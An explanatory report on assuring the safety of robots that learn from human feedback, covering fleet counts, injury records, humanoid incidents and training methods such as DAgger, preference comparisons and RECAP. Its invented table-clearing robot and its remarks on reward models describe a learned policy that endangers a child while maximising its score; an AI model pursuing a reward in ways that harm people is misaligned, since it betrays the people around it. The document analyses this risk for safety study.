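# Safety assurance for robots that learn from human feedback and work near people

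## What are these robots, and what would it mean to assure their safety?

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that others can check, that a machine will not cause unacceptable harm to people who use it or stand near it. For most of the history of robotics, engineers did this for machines that repeated motions a programmer had specified. Some robots now run on programs that learned their movements from human feedback, which can be demonstrations, ratings, comparisons, interventions or physical corrections. Makers want to put these robots in several places, including care homes and kitchens, that have no room for a fence to separate them from people.

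A robot can be safe without anyone being able to assure its safety. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, a position paper on robots that work beside people in factories, point out that a robot could never harm anyone and still go unused because nobody could show its users beforehand that it would be harmless. They conclude that designers should choose mechanisms whose correct operation is easy to verify. Learned programs are hard to verify in this way.

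### Kinds of robot, and how many there are

The classic industrial robot is a jointed arm behind a fence. It welds, paints or stacks, and people stay out while it moves. Eder and colleagues explain that the maker of such an installation can argue that it is safe by showing that the isolation works, without saying much about the safety of the robot's own technology, which is usually much harder to demonstrate. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before and more than double the number seven years ago. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China.

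Some industrial arms work without a fence, within reach of a person, passing parts or holding a workpiece steady. IFR's headline total does not count them separately. Engineers use the term "collaborative application" because the danger depends on the job as much as on the arm. An arm is more dangerous holding a blade than a rubber gripper, for example. The risk assessment that Eder and colleagues describe therefore starts from the task that the robot and worker share, and considers the sharpness and weight of the tool, the speed of the arm and its distance from the worker. Even then, the force of a contact and the part of the body it hits vary from person to person.

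Mobile service robots carry goods through warehouses and hospitals, guide visitors or clean floors. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports 2025 sales of almost 250,000 service robots for professional use, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and 34.2 million for consumers. These figures count sales, not robots in use, and come from a sample of 238 suppliers, which IFR does not scale up to the whole industry. The consumer robots are mostly mass-market household machines. A floor cleaner that bumps someone's ankle does little damage, but an arm that can lift a full casserole dish could cause a more serious injury.

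Humanoids are shaped roughly like a person and usually have two arms. Those that walk depend on actively controlled stability, meaning they need continuous power and control to stay balanced, so they may fall when switched off. This is a problem because cutting the power is the oldest protective measure in the field.

Counts of humanoid robots vary widely. IFR counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids (over 140 cm) sold worldwide in 2025 for commercial and professional work, excluding research and entertainment. It adds that current applications often need teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. The large numbers for 2026 come from the Chinese government. According to Zhang (2026), in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, Wei Wei of the industry ministry said production was above 40,000 by the end of June, with more than 100,000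 expected for the year. Global Times (2026) reports the 40,000 as output for the first half of 2026.

Market researchers count far fewer. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites IDC's figure of just over 19,000 robots shipped by China in those six months, which implies about 24,000 worldwide. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research's count of just over 22,000 worldwide and its forecast of more than 50,000 for the full year. Unsold stock or a looser definition of "humanoid" could explain the gap, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. The shipment counts are probably the better guide to how many robots have reached customers.

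Few of those customers are households. Much of the Chinese demand comes from research laboratories and state-owned firms, according to Republic World's *China Can Build Humanoids at Scale*. In the same article, the technology analyst Samm Sacks calls most humanoids performative rather than functional and sees a long way to go before people will want them at home looking after children or elderly relatives. In August 2025 IFR likewise doubted that households would adopt them as helpers on a mass scale in the near or medium term. But Zhang reports that a Chinese government programme is testing and deploying robots in more than 300 uses, including household services. Home robots are therefore still mostly at the trial stage.

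### From programmed motion to a trained policy

A technician programs a factory arm by storing a series of positions and the speeds between them. The controller then calculates where every joint will be at each instant. The motion is a function of time, *q*(*t*), which anyone can compute before the arm has power. Sensors may start the cycle, pause it or make small corrections, but the path can still be read from the program.

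A fixed program works well when objects are always in the same place, such as boxes that arrive at one spot on a conveyor, but not when their positions vary, as those of cups on a dining table do. Robots that learn from demonstration appeal to manufacturers, Eder and colleagues write, because a worker with no programming skill can teach them a new task, and nobody has to rewrite the program each time the job changes.

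Such a robot learns a policy, the trained program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. In symbols, *a* = π(*o*, *ℓ*), where *a* is the movement, *o* is the current observation (camera images, joint angles, perhaps touch) and *ℓ* is the instruction. The policy π is typically a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Programmers do not choose these numbers individually, and an inspector can learn almost nothing from reading them.

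The most ambitious policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot movements. Developers commonly start with a network trained on a large collection of pictures and text, so that it can connect the word "mug" with the look of a mug, and then train it further on recordings of robots at work. In use, the model runs in a loop. Software converts the image and the words into lists of numbers, which the network combines to produce a short command. For an arm, this might be seven numbers: three for how far the gripper shifts, three for how it turns and one for how wide its fingers open. The arm moves, the cameras take a new image, and the loop repeats, often several times a second.

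An invented example makes the safety problem concrete. A household robot has wheels, one arm and a gripper. Its owners and its maker have trained it, by demonstration and correction, to clear the table after dinner. Someone says "clear the table" while a child and an older person are still in the room. It could hurt one of them in at least four ways:

1. Collision. The arm hits the child, or traps a small hand between the gripper and the edge of the table.
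2. Fall. The older person trips over the base, which has stopped in the way to the door, or the robot tips over while it reaches for a heavy dish.
3. A dropped or dangerous object. Hot soup spills, a glass breaks at the child's feet, or a carving knife sticks out of the gripper as the arm swings round.
4. Wrong judgement of the situation. The robot clears away the saucer that holds the older person's evening tablets, or gently holds out the knife to the child, who has reached for it.

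Force and speed describe the first of these quite well and the last hardly at all. Handing a knife to a child is a semantic hazard, a danger that comes from what an action means in context, and a robot can do it slowly, smoothly and without touching anyone. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with less research on cybersecurity, standards, and social and ethical questions.

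### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard. The knife on the table is one, and so is the moving arm. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. The knife is the same hazard in a flat that children never visit, but the risk is lower there. A maker who cannot remove a hazard may still be able to reduce the risk, for instance by having the robot leave all cutlery alone until the room is empty. No useful machine is free of risk, so "safe" in this field means that the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated use.

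Part of the risk reduction usually comes from safety functions, which are the parts of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The standard example is the protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor detects a person too close. If the stop breaks without any sign, nobody notices until it is needed.

Engineers therefore grade safety functions by how rarely they fail in that dangerous way. The machinery standard ISO 13849 defines these grades, called performance levels, from a (weakest) to e (strongest). At level d, the average frequency of dangerous failures is at least 10⁻⁷ and below 10⁻⁶ per hour. For a single robot that runs day and night, the upper limit corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 114 years.

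A failure rate low enough that one household would probably never see a failure can still produce regular failures across a manufacturer's fleet. Suppose 100,000 robots each work eight hours a day. Together they run for 292 million hours a year, and at level d we would expect between 29 and 292 dangerous failures of the function in that time. Most would hurt nobody, since an injury also requires a person to be in the wrong place before anyone has found the fault.

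A performance level grades the safety function, meaning the sensors, logic and switches that carry out the stop. It doesn't measure the quality of the policy whose movements the function is meant to interrupt. While our invented robot holds out the knife, every component of its protective stop may be working perfectly, but nothing has happened that would trigger it.

A maker needs an assurance case to cover the robot as a whole. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the table-clearing robot, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for clearing tables in homes with children, on level floors, with an adult in the house. Narrower claims would support this one, such as that the base cannot exceed a certain speed, that the arm stops within a certain distance, and that the robot does not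 pass sharp objects to children. Each of these would be backed by calculations, test results or records from use. Much of the value of an assurance case is that critics can challenge a specific claim. Most critics of this one would start with the claim about sharp objects.

Certification is narrower than safety assurance. An independent body examines a product, or part of it, and confirms in writing that it meets a named set of requirements. Lawmakers use a broader term, conformity assessment, for the procedure by which either the maker or an independent body shows that a product meets legal requirements. Both procedures establish only that the product meets the requirements it was assessed against. For example, certification of a robot's protective stop is useful evidence about the stop, but it doesn't show that the rest of the robot is safe.

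### Why the classical method fits a programmed arm

The specification for a robot arm that stacks boxes consists of the path *q*(*t*), a speed limit and a volume of space that the arm must not leave. An engineer has to confirm that the arm stays inside that volume and under that limit throughout its cycle. Time is the only variable and the cycle lasts perhaps twelve seconds, so the engineer can check all of it, put the fence outside the volume, open the gate to see whether the arm stops, and sign off. Tomorrow's cycle will be the same as today's. If the arm does something else, everyone can agree that it is a fault because it departs from the written specification.

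For the table-clearing policy, the matching check would be that π(*o*, *ℓ*) is a safe movement for every observation *o* the robot might have. Nobody can list those observations. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 brightness levels in each of three colours, can take more than 10^360,000 different values. Nearly all of these are random noise that no camera will record, but there are still far too many realistic images, such as one of a jug half hidden behind bread, to check. A more basic problem is that no one has written down what the safe movement would be in each case. The demonstrations show what some people did at some tables, but they don't specify what must hold at other tables.

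A safe demonstration also does not guarantee that the movement a robot learns from it will be safe. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstrator. The robot succeeded, but it moved its hand quite differently from the person because its hand and grip were different. An assessor who had approved the demonstrated movement would have had to assess the learned one from scratch.

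According to Eder and colleagues, traditional assurance assumes that a system is in its final form before anyone uses it and that its makers can predict every condition it will face. They had in mind robots that learn new tasks on the factory floor, which break the first assumption. A maker today can restore it by freezing the policy before sale, so that the robot in the kitchen runs the same policy that was tested in the laboratory. Freezing the policy doesn't help the maker predict every condition the robot will face, nor does it supply the missing specification.

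The difference between programmed and trained robots is partly one of degree. A delivery robot with hand-written navigation software also meets corridors its programmers never saw, and its code has bugs. But a reviewer can open that code, find the lines that deal with a person in the path, and test them. A trained network may have no such lines. In January 2026 IFR, an industry body, wrote that AI-driven autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex and also more necessary.

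Engineers can still write a specification for what surrounds the policy. A speed limit, a zone the arm may not enter and a stop button can all work whatever movement the network outputs. Eder and colleagues also suggest moving part of the assurance to the time of use, with a monitor that checks only the robot's current behaviour instead of everything it might ever do. This is a far smaller task, but someone must still state each rule in a form that a program can check, and "stay below 250 millimetres per second" is much easier to state that way than "do not give the child anything that could hurt her".

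## Whom have robots hurt so far?

Robots have killed factory workers since the 1970s, and nearly all injury statistics on robots still come from factories, where most robots followed fixed programs. Humanoids have hurt people too, mainly at public shows. Press reports and videos cover those cases, but there are no statistics on them.

### Deaths at work

The first person known to have been killed by a robot in the United States was Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that the plant's automated inventory system had a fault on 25 January 1979, so Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle, which was still running, crushed him from behind. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. Nothing in Posch's account suggests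 that the robot departed from its program.

Officials seem to have lost track of this death, because when a die-casting robot killed an operator in 1984, the US public health agency, CDC (1985), called it the first documented case in the country. The operator had crossed a safety rail to clear up scrap metal, three weeks after a one-week robotics course. In Japan in 1981, Posch writes, a maintenance worker named Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. He then set the robot off by accident, and his colleagues didn't know how to stop it.

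*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the fullest American count. Layne, who works at NIOSH, the government's research institute for occupational safety, searched the written descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths, spread fairly evenly over 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases, the robot struck or caught the person while moving under its own power.

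At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. Where the job was described, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A fence gives little protection to someone who has to go inside it because the robot has stopped working properly. A home has no fence around the robot and no maintenance crew, so if a fork jams the table-clearing robot's gripper, an adult in the room will probably reach in to free it.

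Layne believes his search missed cases. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reported an earlier figure from NIOSH researchers of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found and over a shorter period. Different definitions of "robot" could explain some of the gap, since Layne notes that no unambiguous definition exists. Either way, the known deaths come to two or three a year in a country with a very large manufacturing workforce.

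### Injuries that people survived

Since 2015, OSHA, the US federal workplace safety regulator, has required employers to report any work-related amputation, inpatient hospital stay or loss of an eye within 24 hours. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly cutting off fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mainly broke legs and feet.

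Less serious injuries are far more common. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, the largest collection so far. In 85% of them the worker needed only medical care or missed at most a week of work. Six workers could never work again, and their claims made up about half of the total cost.

The "robot-related" claims in this study include more than robots hitting people. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting robot parts or loading a machine, and in 19% of all claims the robot had no power at the time. Suresh and colleagues also classed 76% of the claims as "collaborative", based on the type of task, such as assembly or welding, and on descriptions of one to three sentences. This does not mean that three quarters of the injuries involved arms built to work without a fence.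 For more than half of the claims, they could not tell whether the robot had a cage.

Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. The drop is encouraging because robots became more common over the same years. But the researchers could not calculate injury rates, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every employer. Most very large employers insure themselves and do not appear in the data.

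Robot injuries in South Korea were similarly concentrated in factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. In Ohio, healthcare and social assistance accounted for only 12 claims in twenty years.

We can learn little about trained robots from these numbers. Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues recorded whether a robot's movements were programmed or learned, and Layne thought most of his cases involved traditional industrial machines. The Ohio data end in 2020 and the OSHA reports that Sanders and colleagues used end in 2022, before humanoids sold in the thousands.

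### Humanoids in front of an audience

The worst well-documented injury caused by a humanoid robot happened on 12 November 2025 at the science museum in Xiangyang, in China's Hubei province. A kindergarten class was standing around a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree when the robot stepped forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. A staff member was controlling the robot with a remote. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error with the controls.

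The girl's mother disputes parts of the museum's account. She told the Chinese outlet 紫牛新闻 that there was no barrier and nobody guarding the children (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026). The museum calls the event a rehearsal, but she points to a video in which its director invited visitors to dance with the robot. Her family asked for the operator's training records, the robot's operating logs and an investigation report, and received none of them. Without the logs, outsiders cannot check whether the robot was only following the operator's commands. The family settled in August 2026, and the museum was still running robot shows at the end of that month (羊城晚报, *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应*, 2026).

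A similar accident followed on 1 June 2026 at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, where a humanoid robot doing martial-arts moves kicked a boy in the stomach. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, which draws on press reports, says that the robot was probably a Unitree G1, that there were no clear barriers, and that nobody had established the cause. According to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, the boy was not seriously injured, but his mother complained that staff were slow to respond.

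In early 2026, a humanoid robot dancing for customers at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, moved too close to a table and knocked plates and chopsticks off it. Staff had to restrain the robot by hand. An employee said that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*). The company denied that the robot had lost control, saying that all its actions were preprogrammed and that it "was not malfunctioning" (eWeek, *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*). Both accounts can be true, because a robot that performs a scripted dance correctly can still be dangerous if someone starts it beside a table of hot food.

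Several other cases rest on thinner evidence:

- In February 2025 a Unitree H1 lurched at a visitor to a festival in Tianjin, or "attacked" him, in the words of OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025). This is a machine-written entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It mentions a programming or sensor error but gives no evidence for either.
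- In December 2025 a video showed a robot kicking a man in the groin while it copied his movements from a motion-capture suit. Mugglehead's *Martial arts tech fail* puts this down to a delay between the man's movements and the robot's.
- In March 2026 a dancing robot in Shaanxi province allegedly hit a boy in the face, according to Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China*. The cause is unknown.
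- Also in March 2026, a humanoid frightened a woman in her seventies on a street in Macau, and she went to hospital feeling unwell. Police told the news agency Lusa that it never touched her and that an employee of a tutoring centre was operating it, as SOL's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026) reports.

In the cases with a credible account of how the robot was controlled, a person was steering it, moving it by wearing a control suit, or starting a preset routine. None of these cases has been traced to a learned policy that chose the wrong action. This is only weak evidence that learned policies are safe, because show robots mostly perform on command and hardly any humanoids select their own actions near the public.

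A scripted dance can run on top of a trained network. The script sets the robot's target pose, and the network computes the joint movements that get it there without falling over. So a robot described as "preprogrammed" or "remotely operated" may still have a learned component, and the press reports are not detailed enough to show whether these robots did.

Incident databases can add their own errors. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), also machine-written, attributes the Xiangyang injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although local reporters had described a person with a remote control. A count of accidents caused by autonomous robots would be wrong if it relied on such entries.

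### What makers and a former employee have claimed

In mid-2026, makers of humanoid robots said they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. They may well have been sincere. The Xiangyang injury had happened months earlier, but the press did not report it until late August, and a separate company operated the robot and might not have told the maker.

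Whether the statement was also correct depends on what "seriously" means. Most parents would call four lost teeth and a lasting facial scar serious, but an American employer would probably not have had to report the same injury to OSHA unless it led to an inpatient stay. The makers' statement also concerns the past, when most humanoids were fairly light. Some now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and engineers worry that one could lose power and fall on someone.

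In November 2025 a dismissed safety engineer alleged in a lawsuit that the American humanoid maker Figure AI had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. The lawsuit is more about danger than recorded injuries, and a ruling in his favor on why he was fired would not by itself show how often the robots hurt people.

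### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Calculating an injury rate requires a count of injuries and a measure of exposure, such as the hours that robots spend within reach of people. Neither exists for humanoids. The fleet is small and new. Unitree, the largest seller, shipped just over 5,500 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Sales figures don't measure exposure, because some robots dance among children while those that the American company Agility has placed in a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

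The injury rate depends heavily on the missing figure, the number of hours robots spend near people. Suppose that 5,500 robots injured five people in a year. That would be one injury per 11,000 hours if each robot spent ten hours near people that year, or one per 1.1 million hours if each spent a thousand. Both assumptions are plausible for some robots. Exposure is also changing quickly. China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025, and one forecast puts it above 10 billion in 2026, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026).

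Injuries are also poorly counted. OSHA's rule covers injuries to workers, so it excludes near misses and injuries to children in the audience. Even if the robot in the Cupertino dance had missed a waiter's head by a centimetre, the rule would not have required a report. For workers, CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* says there are no standard codes for robot injuries and the data systems lack detail on how incidents happen. In China, an amusement-park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that show operators have no common standard and don't know what would count as compliance.

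That leaves the incidents that someone filmed and shared, which are not a representative sample. A video of a kick to the groin spreads because people find it funny. The museum's own cameras recorded the kick in Xiangyang, but the public heard nothing about it for nine months. Unitree comes up in most of the cases, but that may be only because it sells many robots and they are popular for shows. Injuries are probably hardest to count in homes. If a household robot pinched an older person's hand, the injury would probably appear in none of these sources unless the family sued or posted a video.

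## How does a robot learn from human feedback?

People can give a robot feedback by showing it what to do or by judging what it did. Demonstrations and takeovers supply examples of the right movement, and training turns these directly into a policy. Ratings, comparisons and pushes on the arm indicate what people like. Software uses them to estimate a score for behaviour, and the robot then looks for movements that score highly. A robot that copies people can be dangerous if it copies them badly, whereas one that maximises a score can be dangerous even when it does exactly what the score rewards.

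### Copying demonstrations

Sensors record a person doing the task. The person may move the robot's arm by hand or steer it from a distance. The work can be very repetitive. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. At Sunday Robotics, which is developing a wheeled home robot called Memo, operators do real chores themselves instead of steering a robot. They wear $400 gloves whose sensors record grip strength and finger position, according to Jacobs in *The age of household robots might finally be here*.

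Software then cuts each recording into pairs of an observation *o* and the movement *a* that the person made at that moment. Training adjusts the numbers inside the policy to make the average gap between π(*o*) and *a* as small as possible. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) call this the traditional approach in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They explain that it ignores how the robot's own movements affect what it sees next, so one small error can lead to others.

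Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot guides its arm through the job 50 times, at 40 seconds a time. If the robot records 50 pairs a second, she produces 100,000 examples. The robot learns a policy that reaches for plates much as she does. But if she always carried the carving knife round the far side of the table because the child sits on the near side, the recordings contain the detour but not the reason for it. When the child changes seats, the robot might adjust its route or might carry the knife straight past the child, because a policy that does either would fit the 100,000 examples equally well.

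### Taking over when the robot goes wrong

Demonstrators rarely make the robot's mistakes, so they rarely show it how to recover from one. Ross and colleagues designed a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to fill this gap:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and software trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot tries the task with that policy.
3. For each situation the robot got into, the expert supplies the movement they would have made.
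4. Software adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The robot tries again with the new policy, and the loop repeats. At the end, the developer keeps whichever policy does best in a separate test.

In the early rounds the expert can make some of the movements, because a poor policy leads to situations that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing video game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where a crash does no physical harm.

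The third step is awkward with a real machine because the expert has to give the right movement while the policy is making a different one, like a driving instructor turning a steering wheel that isn't connected to the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this can reduce safety, because the expert is not fully in control. They also expect it to produce worse labels, because the controls seem to respond late.

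In Kelly and colleagues' human-gated version of DAgger, the expert watches the robot, decides when to take control, steers it out of trouble and then hands control back. The expert's movements during the takeover become new training examples. They found that this worked better than DAgger and plain copying on a driving task, in simulation and with a real car. However, the training examples include only the recoveries that the expert noticed were needed. If the gripper passes close to a child's face while the expert is watching a wobbling glass, the expert won't correct it.

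### Rating the robot as it acts

Many people who could not steer a robot can still tell whether it is doing well. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) proposed a way to train a machine from such reactions. The trainer watches the machine act and gives positive or negative signals, for instance by pressing one of two buttons. Software uses the signals to fit a function *H*(*s*, *a*), which predicts how the trainer would rate movement *a* in situation *s*. *H* is a simple reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour by predicted human approval. The machine then makes the movement with the highest predicted rating.

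Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, adds up the rewards that a movement is likely to bring later. TAMER uses only the predicted rating of the next movement. Knox and Stone reason that a human trainer already has the later consequences in mind, so a "good" covers them. This makes training quick. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), trainers from outside computer science were told they would have about ten minutes to practice and fifteen minutes to train a Tetris player.

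Researchers have also used TAMER on a physical robot. In a home, though, each rating would arrive slightly after the movement it concerns, so the software would have to work out which of the last few movements the person meant. The robot would also get its first "bad" for swinging a knife towards a child only after it had done so.

### Comparing two attempts

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts they prefer than to score one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes a training method based on such comparisons. A person watches two short clips and picks one, calls them equally good, or says they can't compare them. The method counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards pairs the person can't compare.

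Software then fits a reward model *R* that gives every clip a score, usually by scoring each moment and adding the results. It links scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*R*(A)) / (exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. If A scores 1 more than B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*R*(B)) gives a probability of *e* / (*e* + 1), or about 0.73, that a person chooses A. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.50. Chess ratings work in the same way, and a score difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

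Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave it, so choices the model gave a low probability change the scores most. The robot then practises, in simulation or in reality, and training shifts its policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the procedure as a cycle of four phases: collecting attempts, getting comparisons, fitting the reward model and improving the policy. The new policy then produces new attempts to compare.

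Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot sees two clips on her phone. In clip A, the arm waits until the child has left her chair before lifting the knife, and the job takes 50 seconds. In clip B, the arm carries the knife past the child and finishes in 35 seconds. Earlier comparisons have mostly favoured speed, so the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 3, and predicts a 27% chance that the owner will choose A. She chooses A, which gives a penalty of 1.31, compared with 0.31 if she had chosen B. Training reduces this penalty by raising A's score and lowering B's. After more such choices, A scores higher than B, and the policy produced by the next round of practice is more likely to wait.

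She may have disliked the knife, the distance from the child or the speed of the arm in clip B, and only further comparisons can show which. Someone also had to produce clip B, which means having the robot carry a knife past a real child unless the clip comes from a simulation or a test with a dummy.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that people's choices are noisy in one particular way. *B-Pref* (2021) warns that the software may infer preferences poorly when people are irrational or biased in ways it doesn't account for. Developers still use this model, for example in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for self-driving vehicles in which people compare two simulated drives and choose the more ethically appropriate one.

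### Pushing the arm

A person standing next to a robot will often push it when it does something wrong. Most controllers that allow this treat the push as a disturbance, so the robot's arm gives way and then returns to its original path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

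Their robot scores a path *ξ* by a short list of features, such as distance from the person or height above the table. Φ(*ξ*) is the list of feature totals along the path, and *θ* is a list of weights that says how much each feature counts. The robot plans the path with the highest weighted total, *θ* · Φ(*ξ*). When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path *ξ*_R smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result, *ξ*_H, as the path the person wanted. It then updates the weights:

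*θ*_new = *θ*_old + *α* (Φ(*ξ*_H) − Φ(*ξ*_R))

The constant *α* sets how strongly the robot reacts to one push. If the corrected path has more of some feature than the planned path, that feature's weight goes up. The robot plans the rest of its movement with the new weights, so the correction takes effect during the task.

The table-clearing robot could use two features, distance from the child and closeness to the table top, each with a weight of 0.5. The planned path totals 4 for the first and 6 for the second. The older person sees the arm heading for the child and pushes it away, which also lifts it a little. The corrected path totals 7 and 5. With *α* = 0.1, the weight on distance from the child rises to 0.8 and the weight on closeness to the table falls to 0.4. The robot then gives the child more room, but it also gives less priority to keeping dishes low, which the person did not intend.

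Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) call this unintended learning in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. It is hard to push a many-jointed arm so that only one feature of its motion changes, so they let each push change only the weight on the feature it affected most. In the example, the weight on the child would still rise to 0.8 and the other weight would stay at 0.5.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original rule on a seven-joint arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high above the table, or failed to avoid a laptop, depending on the task. In all three tasks, participants spent less effort and time pushing when the robot learned from their pushes than when it returned to its old path. The researchers had chosen the correct behaviour and shown it to participants beforehand, so the study is weaker evidence about people who have their own, perhaps vaguer, idea of what the robot should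 do.

The robot learns a handful of weights that an inspector can read, which is an advantage over a large neural network. However, a person has to choose the features in advance. If none of them distinguishes a knife from a spoon, the robot cannot learn to treat knives differently, no matter how many times someone pushes it.

### How a current system combines these methods

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model trained with several kinds of feedback. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops general-purpose models for robots, first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then improved it on one task at a time.

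Operators first add demonstrations of each task. The robot then attempts the task itself, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. During some attempts an operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes, as in human-gated DAgger. Software turns the judgements into rewards by deducting 1 point for every time step and many more if the attempt fails. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success.

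The value function's predictions let the software grade individual movements. Suppose the value function predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 220. The robot has got 80 steps closer in 50 steps, so those movements did 30 steps better than expected. The software labels movements above a threshold "positive" and the others "negative", then trains the policy on all the labeled movements. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of movement that went with good progress. The developers call this method RECAP.

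Every human correction gets the "positive" label automatically. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. If an operator rescued a falling plate by swinging the arm past someone's head, the swing would go into the training data as a good example.

They compared the finished model with the same model after it had trained on demonstrations of the task but before it had practised:

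| Task | What counted as success | Effect of practice and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a T-shirt or shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | About 50% more successes per hour |
| Folding varied laundry, measured on a button-up shirt | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | Successes per hour more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | All steps within 200 seconds, with no critical mistake such as a spill | Successes per hour more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
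| Assembling a cardboard box | Built, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | Successes per hour about doubled |

The robot succeeded in over 90% of attempts on most of these tasks. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. It needed a modest amount of practice, with two rounds of 300 uncorrected attempts for the T-shirts. For the boxes, each round included 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an operator stepped in. In a separate test, the robot learned over two rounds of 600 attempts to stop folding a shirt with the collar face down, and it then succeeded 97% of the time.

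These gains in speed and task success are large, although the company measured them itself. Neither measure includes close passes or contacts with people, and a fast attempt that frightened a bystander would earn full reward unless the rater marked it as a failure.

Other developers have also used RECAP. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to a humanoid robot for shops and, like the original, uses demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

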